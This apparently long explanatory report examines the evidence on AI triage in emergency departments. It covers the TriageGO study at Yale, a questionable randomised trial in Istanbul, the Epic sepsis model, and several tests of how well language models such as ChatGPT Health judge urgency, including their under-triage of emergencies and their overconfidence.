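- Nine emergency departments in Shanghai were piloting the same triage system by mid-2025, according to *Psychological safety and perceived risk are associated with emergency nurses’ intention*. It takes vital signs from the hospital's records, analyses the patient's complaint and recommends a level to the nurse.
- Duke Cancer Institute in North Carolina is extending an AI voice agent on its nurse triage line to all eight of its sites. Hughes (2026), in *Duke Cancer Institute to roll out AI agent to nurse triage line*, reports that a pilot cut the share of calls going straight to triage nurses by nearly two-thirds.
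- Emergency departments in Glasgow now have kiosks where patients enter their symptoms, as Yesil (2026), in *NHS Emergency Rooms Deploy Digital Triage Kiosks*, reports, although collecting symptoms is not the same as grading them.

The English plan also weakens the claim that limiting AI to administration forgoes the largest benefit. The same announcement covers AI that takes notes during consultations. In a pilot in the emergency department at St George's Hospital in London, that software saved clinicians an average of 47 minutes per shift, enough for each to see one more patient. No triage tool in the announcement has a comparable hospital result. The NHS is introducing both kinds of AI at once, so a health service with enough money and staff doesn't have to choose which to introduce first.

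A hospital that uses AI for administration first still has to count the patients its triage nurses miss in the meantime. These patients are harder to notice than those harmed by software. If a patient dies after a tool misgrades them, the family can ask why the hospital bought it, but if a nurse without a tool makes the same mistake, the family is unlikely to ask whether software would have caught it.

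### Letting the software decide

Emanuel, Baker-Butler and colleagues made the best-known argument for autonomy in *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, published in the medical journal JAMA in August 2026. They argue that once AI alone consistently outperforms clinicians alone at a task, a clinician who corrects the AI usually makes the results worse.

Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) cites a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, which found that pairing people with AI improved results where people were better than the AI and worsened them where the AI was better. epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) reports that GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92% for diagnostic reasoning, while physicians using it scored 76%. Emanuel and colleagues argue that pairing can worsen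 results because experts tend to distrust algorithms even when they know the algorithm is more accurate, and because clinicians who rely on AI may lose the skill they need to check it.

Having a nurse check the software's triage grades can create more errors than it fixes. Suppose the software grades 100,000 patients and gets 2,000 wrong, and a nurse who reviews every grade corrects 1,400 of the errors. If the nurse also wrongly changes 1.5% of the 98,000 correct grades, that creates 1,470 new errors. The nurse has to be more careful as the software improves. With only 100 wrong grades, of which the nurse corrects 70, the review adds errors overall if the nurse wrongly changes more than about one in 1,400 correct grades.

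The case for removing the nurse assumes that all errors are equally bad, but in triage a missed emergency is worse than over-triage. A hospital could let nurses raise the software's urgency grade but never lower it. Overrides would then cause over-triage, but they couldn't turn a correct grade into a missed emergency. A nurse can also see that a patient is grey and sweating, which may not be in the software's data. The case for removing the nurse is strongest where both have the same information, which they often don't at a triage desk.

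Emanuel and colleagues say AI now rivals or beats physicians at gathering information, diagnosis, choosing tests, prescribing treatment and managing chronic disease, but they do not list triage. *Emergency Department Packed to the Gills?* (Berthold, 2024) reports a test closer to triage, in which GPT-4 picked the more urgent of two emergency patients in 88% of 500 pairs, compared with 86% for a physician. Each pair set a serious condition against a less urgent one, such as a stroke against a broken wrist, whereas the hard decisions in triage are between patients closer in urgency. The lead researcher, Christopher Williams, said that AI needed clinical trials before emergency departments could use it responsibly.

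Models have improved greatly since then, and epocrates notes that most of the systems in the JAMA essay's evidence are also out of date, so the essay's estimate of AI's ability is probably too low. Greater ability doesn't resolve Ranji's objection, in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, that doing a task better may not leave patients better off. He cites a randomised trial in Kenyan clinics where AI improved the records of diagnoses and treatment plans but not the rate of treatment failure. Clinicians made the decisions in that trial, so its result is a warning for the moderate version too.

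Other physicians reject autonomous AI more bluntly. In Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026), John Whyte, head of the American Medical Association, doubts that anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them in an emergency room.

Emanuel and colleagues concede that most of their evidence comes from simulated cases, that some studies still find physicians as good as AI or better, and that language models can behave unpredictably under adversarial testing. They expect autonomous AI to be ready for "some, maybe many" workflows by 2030, so even they don't argue for handing over triage today. Two of them also have a financial interest. Neal Khosla runs an AI clinic company, and Vinod Khosla has invested in that company and in OpenAI.

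Southwick's (2026) interview, *Ezekiel Emanuel*, records further concessions. Emanuel says hospitals will still need doctors who can work without AI when a cyberattack or power cut takes the computers down. He wants better data on how often doctors misdiagnose patients, because without it nobody can tell what error rate AI has to beat. He also accepts that the public is "a little more forgiving of death by human than death by machine". He says AI will inevitably make mistakes, and that nobody has yet settled who will be responsible for them.

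## What happened when hospitals gave triage nurses a risk model

Few hospitals have measured what happens once their triage nurses start using AI. Three emergency departments in the Yale New Haven Health System, in the north-eastern United States, did so between 2020 and 2023. They gave their nurses TriageGO, the commercial successor to e-triage, and researchers compared the 180 days before each department adopted it with the 180 days after.

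### How TriageGO grades a patient

The nurse records the patient's age, sex, main complaint, vital signs and means of arrival, as usual. TriageGO combines these with the patient's active medical problems and estimates the risk of three outcomes, which *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* defines as follows:

- Critical care: the patient dies in the hospital or goes to intensive care.
- Emergency surgery: the patient has an operation within 12 hours of leaving the emergency department's care.
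- Admission: the patient stays in the hospital.

*What if AI ran ER triage?* (2025), a news article about the Yale departments, identifies the model as a random forest, which averages the results of many decision trees. Each tree sorts patients with a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether oxygen saturation is below 92%.

The risks of critical care and emergency surgery decide whether TriageGO recommends level 1 or 2, and the chance of admission separates the lower levels. Suppose the 57-year-old with the cough has a 7% risk of critical care, a 1% risk of emergency surgery and a 40% chance of admission. If the threshold for level 2 is a 5% risk of critical care, TriageGO recommends level 2, the same as the handbook. If the patient's risk of critical care were only 3%, the 40% chance of admission would decide, and the recommendation might be level 3. (All these numbers are invented.)

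To find the reasons it shows the nurse, TriageGO uses Shapley values, a method from game theory that divides a prediction among the inputs that produced it. If the average patient has a 2% risk and this patient has a 7% risk, the method might attribute three of the five extra percentage points to low oxygen saturation and two to fast breathing. The nurse sees this explanation written as a sentence and can still enter a different triage level from the one TriageGO recommends.

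None of the three outcomes covers a patient in anaphylactic shock who goes home the same day, so the nurse would have to overrule a low-urgency recommendation.

### Fewer missed patients and fewer urgent grades

*Impact of Artificial Intelligence–Based Triage Decision Support on Emergency Department Care* (Taylor, Chmura and colleagues, 2025) analysed 174,648 visits to the three departments. Before TriageGO, nurses gave level 1 or 2 to 78.8% of the patients who turned out to need critical care. With it, that share rose to 83.1%.

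Suppose 100,000 patients arrive and 2,000 of them need critical care. Nurses would grade 424 of those 2,000 too low without the tool and 338 with it, so 86 more patients would get an urgent grade.

The share of all patients given an urgent grade (level 1 or 2) fell from 27.3% to 24.9%. If nurses had missed fewer patients simply by being more cautious, that share would have risen. Fewer missed patients and fewer urgent grades together suggest that nurses had become better at recognizing which patients were urgent, but the patients themselves may have changed instead.

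Detection of patients who needed emergency surgery did not improve. This may matter less than it seems, because some of them, such as people with uncomplicated appendicitis, can safely wait a short time at level 3.

The largest change was at the less urgent end of the scale, where the share of patients at levels 4 and 5 rose from 23.9% to 35.4%. Level 3 shrank from 48.8% to 39.7%. This let more patients use the fast track. The median stay in the department fell from 311 minutes to 292, and the researchers attribute 15.6 of those 19 minutes to the tool after adjusting for other factors. *What if AI ran ER triage?* reports that patients also reached their first care area sooner, and that the sickest patients moved on to critical care more than two hours earlier.

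The researchers did not follow patients after they left the emergency department, so nobody knows whether fewer of them died. Sax and colleagues found that under-triage of high-acuity patients delayed their care by eight minutes on average. A better grade would therefore probably make little difference to most of the 86 patients in the example. It would mainly help the few for whom a short delay is dangerous.

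### What else could explain the improvement

The study had no control group, and other changes in a department over the year could have affected the results. The first department started using TriageGO in May 2021, so its "before" period began in November 2020, during the pandemic, when many Americans with minor complaints were avoiding hospitals. If they came back in the following months, the share of low grades would have risen and the average stay would have fallen even without the software.

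The seasons are a problem too. At both the first department and the last, which started in April 2023, the "before" period was mostly winter and the "after" period mostly summer. Winter brings more pneumonia and fuller wards, while summer brings more minor injuries.

These explanations account for the shorter stays better than they account for the improved detection of critical illness. There is no obvious reason for nurses to recognise a larger share of critically ill patients in summer, although shorter queues may give them more time to think. The staggered start also supports the researchers' case, because an event such as the end of a pandemic wave would not have affected all three departments' comparisons in the same way. Still, three departments are too few to rule out coincidence. Ashour and El-Banna judged a related multisite study by Hinson and colleagues to be at serious risk of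 bias because it, too, was a before-and-after comparison with no control group.

The people who tested TriageGO also had reasons to want it to succeed. Scott Levin and Jeremiah Hinson, who co-wrote the Yale study, are entitled to royalties from the technology. Both work for a subsidiary of Danaher, which also owns Radiometer, the company that sells the tool, and the maker funded the research. This doesn't make the figures wrong, but the researchers made many choices that could have favoured the tool, such as which months to compare and which factors to adjust for, and no independent team has repeated the work.

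A neighbouring department without the tool would have been a useful comparison. If its nurses had also improved over the same months, the software would account for less of the improvement.

### Nurses who agreed with the tool

The nurses recorded whether they agreed with each TriageGO recommendation, and their results differed greatly depending on how often they agreed. Those who often agreed generally outperformed TriageGO on its own, while those who rarely agreed always did worse than it.

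This could mean that nurses should trust the tool more, but Taylor and colleagues point out that the nurses who agreed with it often may have been better nurses. If TriageGO is usually right, a skilled nurse will usually agree with it even without looking at the screen, while a weaker nurse will disagree more often and be wrong more often. The same nurses' records from before the tool arrived would help separate the two explanations. If the nurses who agreed often were already more accurate then, much of the difference came from the nurses.

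Either way, the result weakens the argument that clinicians who correct AI usually make things worse. The high-agreement nurses occasionally overruled TriageGO, and they performed better than it did. Taylor and colleagues conclude that keeping the decision with a human is critical.

A 2025 study by Nover and colleagues, as summarised by epocrates, found no such benefit. Nurses at several hospitals predicted at triage whether each patient would be admitted. They identified 64.8% of the patients who were later admitted, while a risk model identified 70.8%. Adding the nurses' predictions to the model's did not improve on the model alone. Nurses may add more when they judge urgency, because admission depends partly on things they may not weigh at triage. The study also combined the two predictions statistically, whereas the Yale nurses saw TriageGO's reasons before they decided.

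### What the hospitals earned

A hospital may want the tool for financial reasons even if it saves no lives. *AI-Based Triage Decision Support*, published in June 2026, used the Yale data to calculate the financial effect. Excluding patients who left early, the three departments treated 81,464 patients in the "before" period and 89,259 in the "after" period. Revenue rose by $15.4 million, from $138.3 million to $153.7 million.

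How much of that was profit depends on the cost of an extra visit. An average visit brought in $1,698 and cost an estimated $1,600. Most of that cost is for staff, buildings and equipment that an emergency department needs however many patients arrive. If an extra visit requires only more supplies and drugs, it costs about $320 and leaves the hospital with nearly $1,400. On that assumption, the three departments gained $12.6 million. If each extra visit costs the full $1,600, the usual assumption in public policy analyses, they gained $0.9 million.

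The choice of method also determines what a hospital should pay for the software. For a full department that becomes 5% more efficient, the break-even price is $66.02 per visit by the first method and $4.69 by the second. If there are no extra patients to treat, the break-even price by the first method is $8.00, which comes from savings on overtime and temporary staff.

These sums depend on TriageGO having brought in the extra patients, which is doubtful. A stay that is 5% shorter frees room for about 5% more patients, but visits rose by 9.6%. Something else must explain much of the remaining increase, and the return of patients after the pandemic is an obvious candidate. The researchers also estimated the costs from national figures instead of measuring them. Danaher funded this study, and its employees wrote much of it.

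Even if the extra revenue was real, it came from insurers and patients. It gives hospitals a reason to buy the tool, which is also why sellers' safety claims should be treated with care.

### A trial in Istanbul

Random assignment would remove most of the doubts about the Yale study. Ashour and El-Banna searched for studies up to December 2025 and included 27. Only one was a randomised trial, and it tested remote triage, not a risk model for nurses in an emergency department.

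Two months later, *Impact of Artificial Intelligence-supported Triage Systems on Emergency Department Management* (Boğa, 2026) reported results that would be decisive if they were reliable. Over 23 days in October and November 2024, nurses at a state hospital in Istanbul graded 6,000 adults with the ESI, 6,000 with the Manchester system, which uses flowcharts to assign one of five colours, and another 6,000 with software from the Polish company Infermedica. The software works differently from TriageGO. The nurse enters the patient's age, sex and one to three symptoms, and the software asks follow-up questions, compares the answers with a database of medical knowledge, and recommends a level.

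The odds of dying in the emergency department were 0.61 times as high with Infermedica as with the ESI, and 0.39 times as high as with the Manchester system. The average wait for a doctor was 15 minutes with Infermedica, 25 with the ESI and 35 with the Manchester system. Complications affected 4.4% of patients with Infermedica, 7.2% with the ESI and 10.3% with the Manchester system.

Infermedica advertises "61% lower odds of mortality" based on this study. The company says it neither conducted nor sponsored the study, and Boğa reports no ties to the company, but the study itself has problems.

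#### Too many deaths

Boğa does not give the number of deaths in the text or tables. We can estimate it roughly from the confidence interval, the range of odds ratios compatible with the data, because more deaths make the interval narrower. An interval of 0.32 to 0.47 implies about 150 deaths with Infermedica and 375 with the Manchester system.

That number is unusually high. *Italian validation of the Manchester Triage System towards short-term mortality* covered 98,443 patients at a hospital in Merano, of whom 237 died within 72 hours. At that rate, about 14 of 6,000 patients would die. Boğa counted only deaths inside the emergency department and excluded patients with unstable vital signs or an immediate need for lifesaving treatment. If the estimate is right, more than 30 patients a day died across the three groups, though they were not in immediate danger when they arrived.

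The effect is also too large for triage to explain. If the shorter wait accounted for the difference between 375 and 150 deaths, cutting 20 minutes saved one life for every 27 patients. Jones and colleagues estimated one extra death for every 82 patients whose move to a ward was delayed beyond six to eight hours. A much shorter delay would have to have been much more deadly for the Istanbul patients.

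#### Groups that don't match

Boğa describes the study as randomised in some places and observational in others. In a randomised trial of this size, the groups should be almost equally ill at the start. Boğa used a single standard, based on vital signs on arrival, symptoms and preliminary diagnoses, to sort all the patients into good, moderate and poor risk. The poor-risk group contained 593 Infermedica patients and 1,198 Manchester patients.

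Chance can't explain a gap like that. Either the Manchester patients were sicker to begin with, which would explain many of the extra deaths, or the triage system influenced a classification that was supposed to be independent of it. Boğa acknowledges that some imbalance may remain and warns against causal conclusions.

#### Figures that don't add up

Two doctors looked for triage errors in 300 charts from each group. The reported error rate for Infermedica is 0.93%, but two errors in 300 would be 0.67% and three would be 1%. The table gives 57 errors among 6,000 patients, although nobody reviewed 6,000 charts. 12,800 patients answered the satisfaction survey, but the table gives scores for all 18,000. The lowest score from any Infermedica patient was 8 out of 10.

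An earlier paper, *The effects of patient triage management strategies on clinical outcomes* (Boğa, 2025), compared the ESI with the Manchester system in 12,000 patients at the same hospital, over a period that overlaps with the later study. One table lists 59 deaths with the ESI and 170 with the Manchester system, but another lists 122 and 328. The earlier paper also puts 1.5% of ESI patients in the group that used the most resources, compared with 41.4% in the later study. A change of definition could explain the difference in resource use, but not the difference in deaths between the two tables.

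#### Approval and registration

The ethics committee approved the Infermedica study in June 2025, seven months after the last patient's visit. It waived individual consent, reasoning that the work used routine data and involved nothing beyond standard care. Yet the hospital normally uses a three-colour system, and Boğa had trained the nurses for 24 hours to use three other systems.

Boğa also mentions no trial registration. Researchers normally register a randomised trial publicly before enrolling anyone and state what they will measure, so readers can tell whether they changed the main outcome after seeing the results. The paper lists mortality as a primary outcome in one paragraph and as a secondary outcome in the next.

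Some of these faults could be careless reporting. But together they mean the trial provides almost no evidence that AI triage saves lives, unless Boğa releases patient-level data that resolve the contradictions. There seems to be no published criticism of the trial so far, and no other randomised trial of triage software for emergency nurses in 2026.

### What a good AUC leaves open

Most of the evidence for risk models therefore still comes from tests on past records. Ashour and El-Banna's pooled AUC of 0.874, published in October 2026, is based on four studies from 2018 to 2021. One of them used a large national registry and accounts for much of the variation in the results, but leaving it out lowers the figure only to 0.865. The wider evidence is poor. Of the 14 studies of prediction models in the review, Ashour and El-Banna judged one to be at low risk of bias, six at high risk and seven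 unclear, mostly because of how the researchers had analysed and validated their models.

Ashour and El-Banna projected 12 to 38 fewer missed cases per 10,000 visits, compared with about nine in the TriageGO example. The difference comes largely from the share of patients who are critically ill. Where a study didn't report this share, they typically assumed between 5% and 10%, while the example assumed 2%. At 5%, TriageGO's improvement would be 21 or 22 cases. The extra false alarms Ashour and El-Banna projected fit the Yale results less well, since nurses there gave fewer urgent grades with the tool than without it.

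The AUC can't show how many false alarms a hospital will get, because it summarizes performance across every possible threshold, including many that no hospital would use. Sensitivity and specificity describe performance at the threshold a hospital chooses. Sensitivity is the share of critically ill patients the model flags, and specificity is the share of other patients it doesn't flag.

Suppose a model has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, and 2% of 10,000 patients are critically ill:

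| | Critically ill | Not critically ill | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 160 | 980 | 1,140 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 8,820 | 8,860 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Of the 1,140 alerts, 160 (about 14%) are correct. The model wrongly flags only one in ten patients who are not critically ill, but these patients outnumber the critically ill 49 to 1. If 10% of patients were critically ill, 47% of the same model's alerts would be correct at the same threshold. A hospital with few critically ill patients can therefore buy a model with an excellent record elsewhere and find that most of its alerts are false.

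Whether 14% is good enough depends on what the nurse does with an alert. If a doctor just sees the patient sooner, six false alarms for each real emergency may be acceptable. Nurses' own urgent grades are no more selective. In the TriageGO example, only about 7% of the patients at level 1 or 2 needed critical care, though many of the others belonged there for other reasons. But if each alert leads to antibiotics, a scan or a bed in the resuscitation room, false alarms use up resources that other patients need, and staff learn to ignore the software.

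### The Epic Sepsis Model

Hospitals have had trouble with risk models before. Epic, the largest supplier of electronic health records to US hospitals, included a model in its software to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals used it, although outsiders had published little about how well it worked.

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), Wong, Otles and colleagues tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. They found an AUC of 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 Epic had reported. At the threshold the hospital used, the model raised an alert for 18% of stays but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. About 12% of the alerts were right, close to the figure in the example above, but the model's sensitivity was much lower.

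These patients were already in the hospital, not newly arrived at triage. Epic overhauled the model in 2022 and advised hospitals to train the new version on their own patients' data before using it. TriageGO's makers had already taken that approach.

Kamran and colleagues reported in 2024 that the original model's AUC fell to roughly the level of guessing when they counted only predictions made before clinicians had begun to act on a suspicion of sepsis. The model apparently relied on signs that doctors were worried, such as the tests they ordered, so it often flagged patients they were already treating. A triage model is less prone to this problem because it makes its prediction when the patient arrives, before any doctor has ordered anything. But it can still learn from the nurse's choice of main complaint, which reflects some of the nurse's judgement.

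## How well language models judge urgency

Most tests of language models in triage use written cases or old records, so they are further removed from patients than the Yale study of TriageGO. One of the most widely reported results, on diagnosis, comes from *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, *Science*, April 2026), which used the records of 76 patients from the emergency department of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

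OpenAI's o1 model and two experienced physicians read the same records and each listed up to five possible diagnoses. They did this three times per patient, with more information each time. Two other physicians, who didn't know which lists came from the model, judged whether each one contained the right diagnosis or something very close to it:

| Stage | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
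| Triage | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Emergency doctor's examination | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

At triage, o1 was right about 51 patients, while the two physicians were right about 42 and 38. The model's lead was largest at this stage, when the record contained the least information.

The two physicians were internists, who mainly look after adults once they are in the hospital, rather than emergency doctors or triage nurses, and they worked from text without seeing the patient. The graders were also internists. Before discussing their differences, they gave the same score to only 54% of the lists, so what counted as "very close" was partly a matter of judgement.

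*Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, reports that all the patients had been admitted to a general medical ward or medical intensive care. The sample therefore left out everyone who went home, such as people with colds and sprains, though triage nurses spend much of their day separating those people from the seriously ill. The triage information given to o1 also included the nurse's note and the acuity level the nurse had already assigned, so the model never had to assign one itself.

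### Why a diagnosis isn't a grade

Two patients can both have asthma, but one needs a doctor now while the other can wait two hours. The urgency depends on how hard each is working to breathe. A nurse can also grade a patient correctly without a diagnosis. Someone who is grey, sweating and confused belongs in level 1 or 2 whatever the cause.

Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) describes one of the Boston patients, who had a blood clot in the lungs and got worse after treatment. The doctors suspected that the medication wasn't working. The model correctly identified the patient's history of lupus, an autoimmune disease, as a possible cause of the decline. That could matter a great deal for treatment, but a clot in the lungs is already an emergency, so linking the decline to lupus would not have moved the patient up the queue.

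Brodeur and colleagues themselves write that emergency decisions often centre on triage, immediate treatment and where the patient goes next, "not diagnostic accuracy".

Diagnosis helps with triage when it reveals a danger the nurse has overlooked. Software that flagged a possible brain bleed or torn aorta from the triage note could have helped some of the under-triaged patients Sax and colleagues studied. Another of the *Science* experiments came closer to testing this, using 18 teaching cases for which doctors had listed the diagnoses nobody should miss. The researchers counted how many of these appeared in each answer based on the triage information alone. An early version of o1 typically named 92% of them, which was not significantly better than GPT-4, senior doctors or doctors in training. With only 18 cases, the experiment could have missed a modest advantage.

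In Harvard Magazine's *AI Outperforms Doctors in Emergency Room Tasks, New Harvard Study Shows*, Adam Rodman, one of the study's senior researchers, suggests running a language model in the background to catch missed diagnoses. He also says the results don't support companies that want to cut doctors out.

### The ChatGPT Health test

In a second study, researchers directly tested how well ChatGPT Health judges urgency. OpenAI launched this consumer tool on January 7, 2026. People use it at home to decide whether to see a doctor, and hospitals don't use it to sort patients. It gives advice with no nurse in between, so its mistakes reach people more directly than those of a triage tool that only advises a nurse.

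Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT Health within days of its launch in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. Their log lists the underlying model as "gpt-5-mini thinking", a smaller member of the GPT-5 family. The team wrote 30 clinical scenarios in two versions each, one with only symptoms and history and one that added measurements such as vital signs and blood tests. They collected 960 responses by running each of the 60 versions under 16 conditions, which varied the patient's race and gender, whether friends or relatives played the symptoms down, and whether the patient had trouble getting care.

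The tool had to choose one of four answers: stay at home, see a doctor in the next few weeks, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department now. Three physicians had independently set the right answer using clinical guidelines. They accepted only one answer for half of the vignettes and either of two neighbouring answers for the other half.

Among the vignettes with one right answer, ChatGPT Health did best in the middle of the urgency scale. It was right in 93% of responses when the patient should see a doctor within weeks, and in 77% when the patient should see one within two days. But it rated 52% of the emergencies as less urgent than they were, and it recommended a doctor's visit for 65% of the patients who could have stayed at home.

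A hospital tool with the same tendency would push patients towards level 3, where nurses in many departments already put more than half of them. Other models may share this tendency, since EQUITRIAGE, a test of fairness in AI triage, found that models rarely assign level 1.

#### When relatives play the symptoms down

Reassurance from friends or relatives made the tool more likely to change its advice in borderline cases, where the physicians accepted two answers. It departed from its usual recommendation in 13.3% of responses with the reassurance and 3.3% without it. The study reports an odds ratio of 11.7, which sounds larger than the fourfold rise in changed answers. Of the 40 changes in both groups, 21 were towards less urgent care and 19 towards more urgent care. Almost all of the borderline emergencies still got one of the two acceptable answers.

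In urgent cases with one right answer, reassurance had no detectable effect. The tool under-triaged 13.4% of them with it and 17.9% without it.

This finding applies to hospitals better than most of the others, because patients often arrive with relatives, and a triage note might record that the patient's husband thinks it is only indigestion. Nurses hear the same remarks, and the study didn't measure how much the remarks influence them.

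#### Warning banners

The tool is also supposed to show a crisis-line banner when a user may be suicidal, but the banner appeared in only four of 14 vignettes about suicidal thoughts. In one of the highest-risk scenarios, it appeared every time the message contained only symptoms and history, but never when the same message also included normal test results. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) quotes Girish Nadkarni, the study's senior author, as saying that the alerts were "inverted relative to clinical risk".

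### Two scenarios behind the 52%

The headline figure comes from 64 responses about only two patients. One is a 36-year-old with asthma who has been wheezing for 12 hours despite using a rescue inhaler four times. The other is a 23-year-old with diabetic ketoacidosis, a complication of diabetes in which acid builds up in the blood. ChatGPT Health under-triaged the asthma patient in 28 of 32 responses and the diabetic patient in 5 of 32.

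When it misjudged the asthma case, it often noted that the patient could still speak in full sentences, and advised seeing a doctor within two days. But where the vignette included measurements, the patient's carbon dioxide was slightly raised, which together with the other readings was a warning sign of respiratory failure. The patient's heart rate of 102 and breathing rate of 22 a minute would also be above the limits at which a triage nurse reconsiders the grade.

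In the diabetic case, one response correctly named early or mild ketoacidosis but didn't send the patient to the emergency department. All five errors occurred when the case included test results, several of which looked reassuring. Without those results, the tool sent the patient to the emergency department all 16 times.

In the published peer reviews of Ramaswamy's paper, one reviewer objected to the small number of emergencies. The researchers agreed that the sample was small but replied that the failures were unambiguous and could seriously harm patients. They then tested four textbook emergencies: a stroke, a severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a torn aorta. ChatGPT Health recommended the emergency department in all 128 responses.

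The reviewer answered that the two sets together made the tool seem better at emergencies than the paper had first suggested. Combined, they contain 33 errors in 192 responses, or 17%. That figure isn't a reliable estimate either, because it depends on how many easy and hard emergencies the researchers wrote. They also ran the second set more than two weeks after the first, and OpenAI may have changed the model in between.

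The same reviewer pointed out that the 960 responses contain much less information than 960 independent responses would. Changing a patient's race or insurance usually left the answer the same, so the 16 conditions amounted to asking nearly the same question 16 times. Testing 50 different emergencies would have been better, even with far fewer responses to each.

A narrower finding still holds. The tool recognised emergencies that were obvious from the description but struggled with one that was still developing. Hospital triage consists largely of judging how long patients can safely wait. In OPB's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026), Nadkarni describes the harder cases as those with an "element of time", where the tool misjudged how long a patient could safely wait.

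### Does the multiple-choice format cause the failures?

OpenAI objected to the method. A spokesperson told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the design "does not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT typically unfold" and gave a misleading picture of real performance. According to Medical Economics, the company said it had built the tool for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions, not for a single recommendation based on one message. It added that only a limited number of users had access and it was still working on safety before a wider release.

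The test did prevent such conversations. The researchers instructed the model to use only the information in the message and to pick exactly one letter from A to D, even if it would normally ask questions first. During peer review, they accepted that open-ended answers might have contained more hedging and conditional advice, and added this to the paper's limitations. But they argued that their tidy vignettes probably made the task easier, because real patients leave things out.

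Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026), in *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*, tested the objection in March. ChatGPT Health wasn't available in Australia, where they work, so they used five other models: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They gave the models 17 scenarios, first with exam-style instructions like the original ones and then as messages a patient might type.

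Accuracy rose from 63.6% with the exam format to 70.1% with ordinary messages. The gain was much larger in the asthma case when the researchers changed only the form of the answer and ran each version 25 times:

| Model | Correct when choosing a letter | Correct in free text |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.2 | 4 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
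| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |

Three of the models recommended emergency care in their own words but chose the letter for a less urgent option. On this case, the answer format caused nearly all of the failure for those three models and none of it for the Claude models.

#### Results with the original wording

Fraile Navarro and colleagues got different results when they used the exact prompts from the ChatGPT Health study. GPT-5.2, which had mostly failed the multiple-choice version of their own asthma case, got both the asthma and diabetic ketoacidosis cases right in all 16 conditions. Claude Opus 4.6 was right in only seven of 16 for asthma and nine of 16 for ketoacidosis, and did worst where someone had played down the symptoms. Removing the exam instructions from the original prompts improved the results of some models and worsened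 those of others.

A multiple-choice format can produce failures, but it doesn't always, and the paper's title overstates its results. The results show that small changes in wording can reverse which model looks safe. The replication also has weaknesses. Language models wrote the scenarios under a clinician's direction, and two of the models being tested, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, decided what each free-text answer recommended. They agreed 94.7% of the time, but a frightened patient might read the same hedged advice differently.

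Fraile Navarro and colleagues also dispute that chatbots would do worse in real conversations than on the vignettes. Patients misdescribe their symptoms, but a chatbot can ask questions, so its advice could turn out better or worse. Healthcare Brew mentions an earlier British study in which ordinary language models gave users the wrong triage advice most of the time. According to OPB, OpenAI responded that an earlier study had used an older version of ChatGPT and that the company has since corrected some of the problems.

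Part of this dispute matters less for a hospital. A triage tool has to assign one of five levels, because the level determines the patient's place in the queue. If a model writes that a patient needs emergency care and then enters level 4, the patient waits. The vignettes' clinical style made them poor imitations of a worried person typing at home, but it is fairly close to the style of a nurse's note. A hospital should test the exact instructions and answer format it plans to use, and test them again whenever either changes.

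### Sixteen models on real triage records

*Performance evaluation and benchmarking across 16 large language models* (Benning, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) used the records of real patients, all 16,107 adults who walked into a German university hospital's emergency department between October 2023 and February 2024. Each model received what the nurse had recorded at triage, such as the complaint and vital signs, and assigned an ESI level. The published abstract does not name the 16 "contemporary" models.

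The researchers measured how closely each model agreed with the nurses using a weighted kappa. This statistic charges each disagreement the square of its distance. If the nurse chose level 2, a model that chooses level 3 is charged one point, and a model that chooses level 5 is charged nine. The formula is:

kappa = 1 − (average charge ÷ average charge expected by chance)

If the average penalty for disagreement is 0.2 and chance alone would produce 0.8, kappa is 0.75. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

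The results ranged from 0.18 to 0.75. The only approach to reach the top of that range led the model through the grading decision step by step, and Benning and colleagues conclude that such instructions seemed to matter more than the model's size or design. This fits the replication's finding about wording, and it is good news for hospitals because changing instructions is much easier than changing a model.

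Agreement was worse on whether the patient belonged in the emergency department or at an urgent care practice, and no model scored above 0.30. NHS England's planned app will make a similar decision, though with a different tool.

These scores measure agreement with nurses rather than accuracy. By the Californian rules, nurses misgrade about a third of visits, so a model that corrected their mistakes would score lower. Such corrections can't explain a kappa as low as 0.18, but a model with a score of 0.75 could be slightly worse or slightly better than the nurses. The sample also left out patients who arrived by ambulance, who tend to be sicker.

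#### Overconfidence

Most of the models were also overconfident. Benning and colleagues compared each model's stated confidence with how often its rating matched the nurse's, and the average gap ranged from about 10 to 36 percentage points.

Having nurses check only the grades for which the software states low confidence works only if its stated confidence is lower when it is wrong. In the peer review file, ChatGPT Health's stated confidence averages 79% for right answers and 76% for wrong ones, and the difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for some vignettes being harder than others.

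#### Different answers to the same question

When Benning and colleagues repeated cases, the output varied substantially in 23% of them. The ordinary risk models in the previous section always produce the same probability from the same vital signs.

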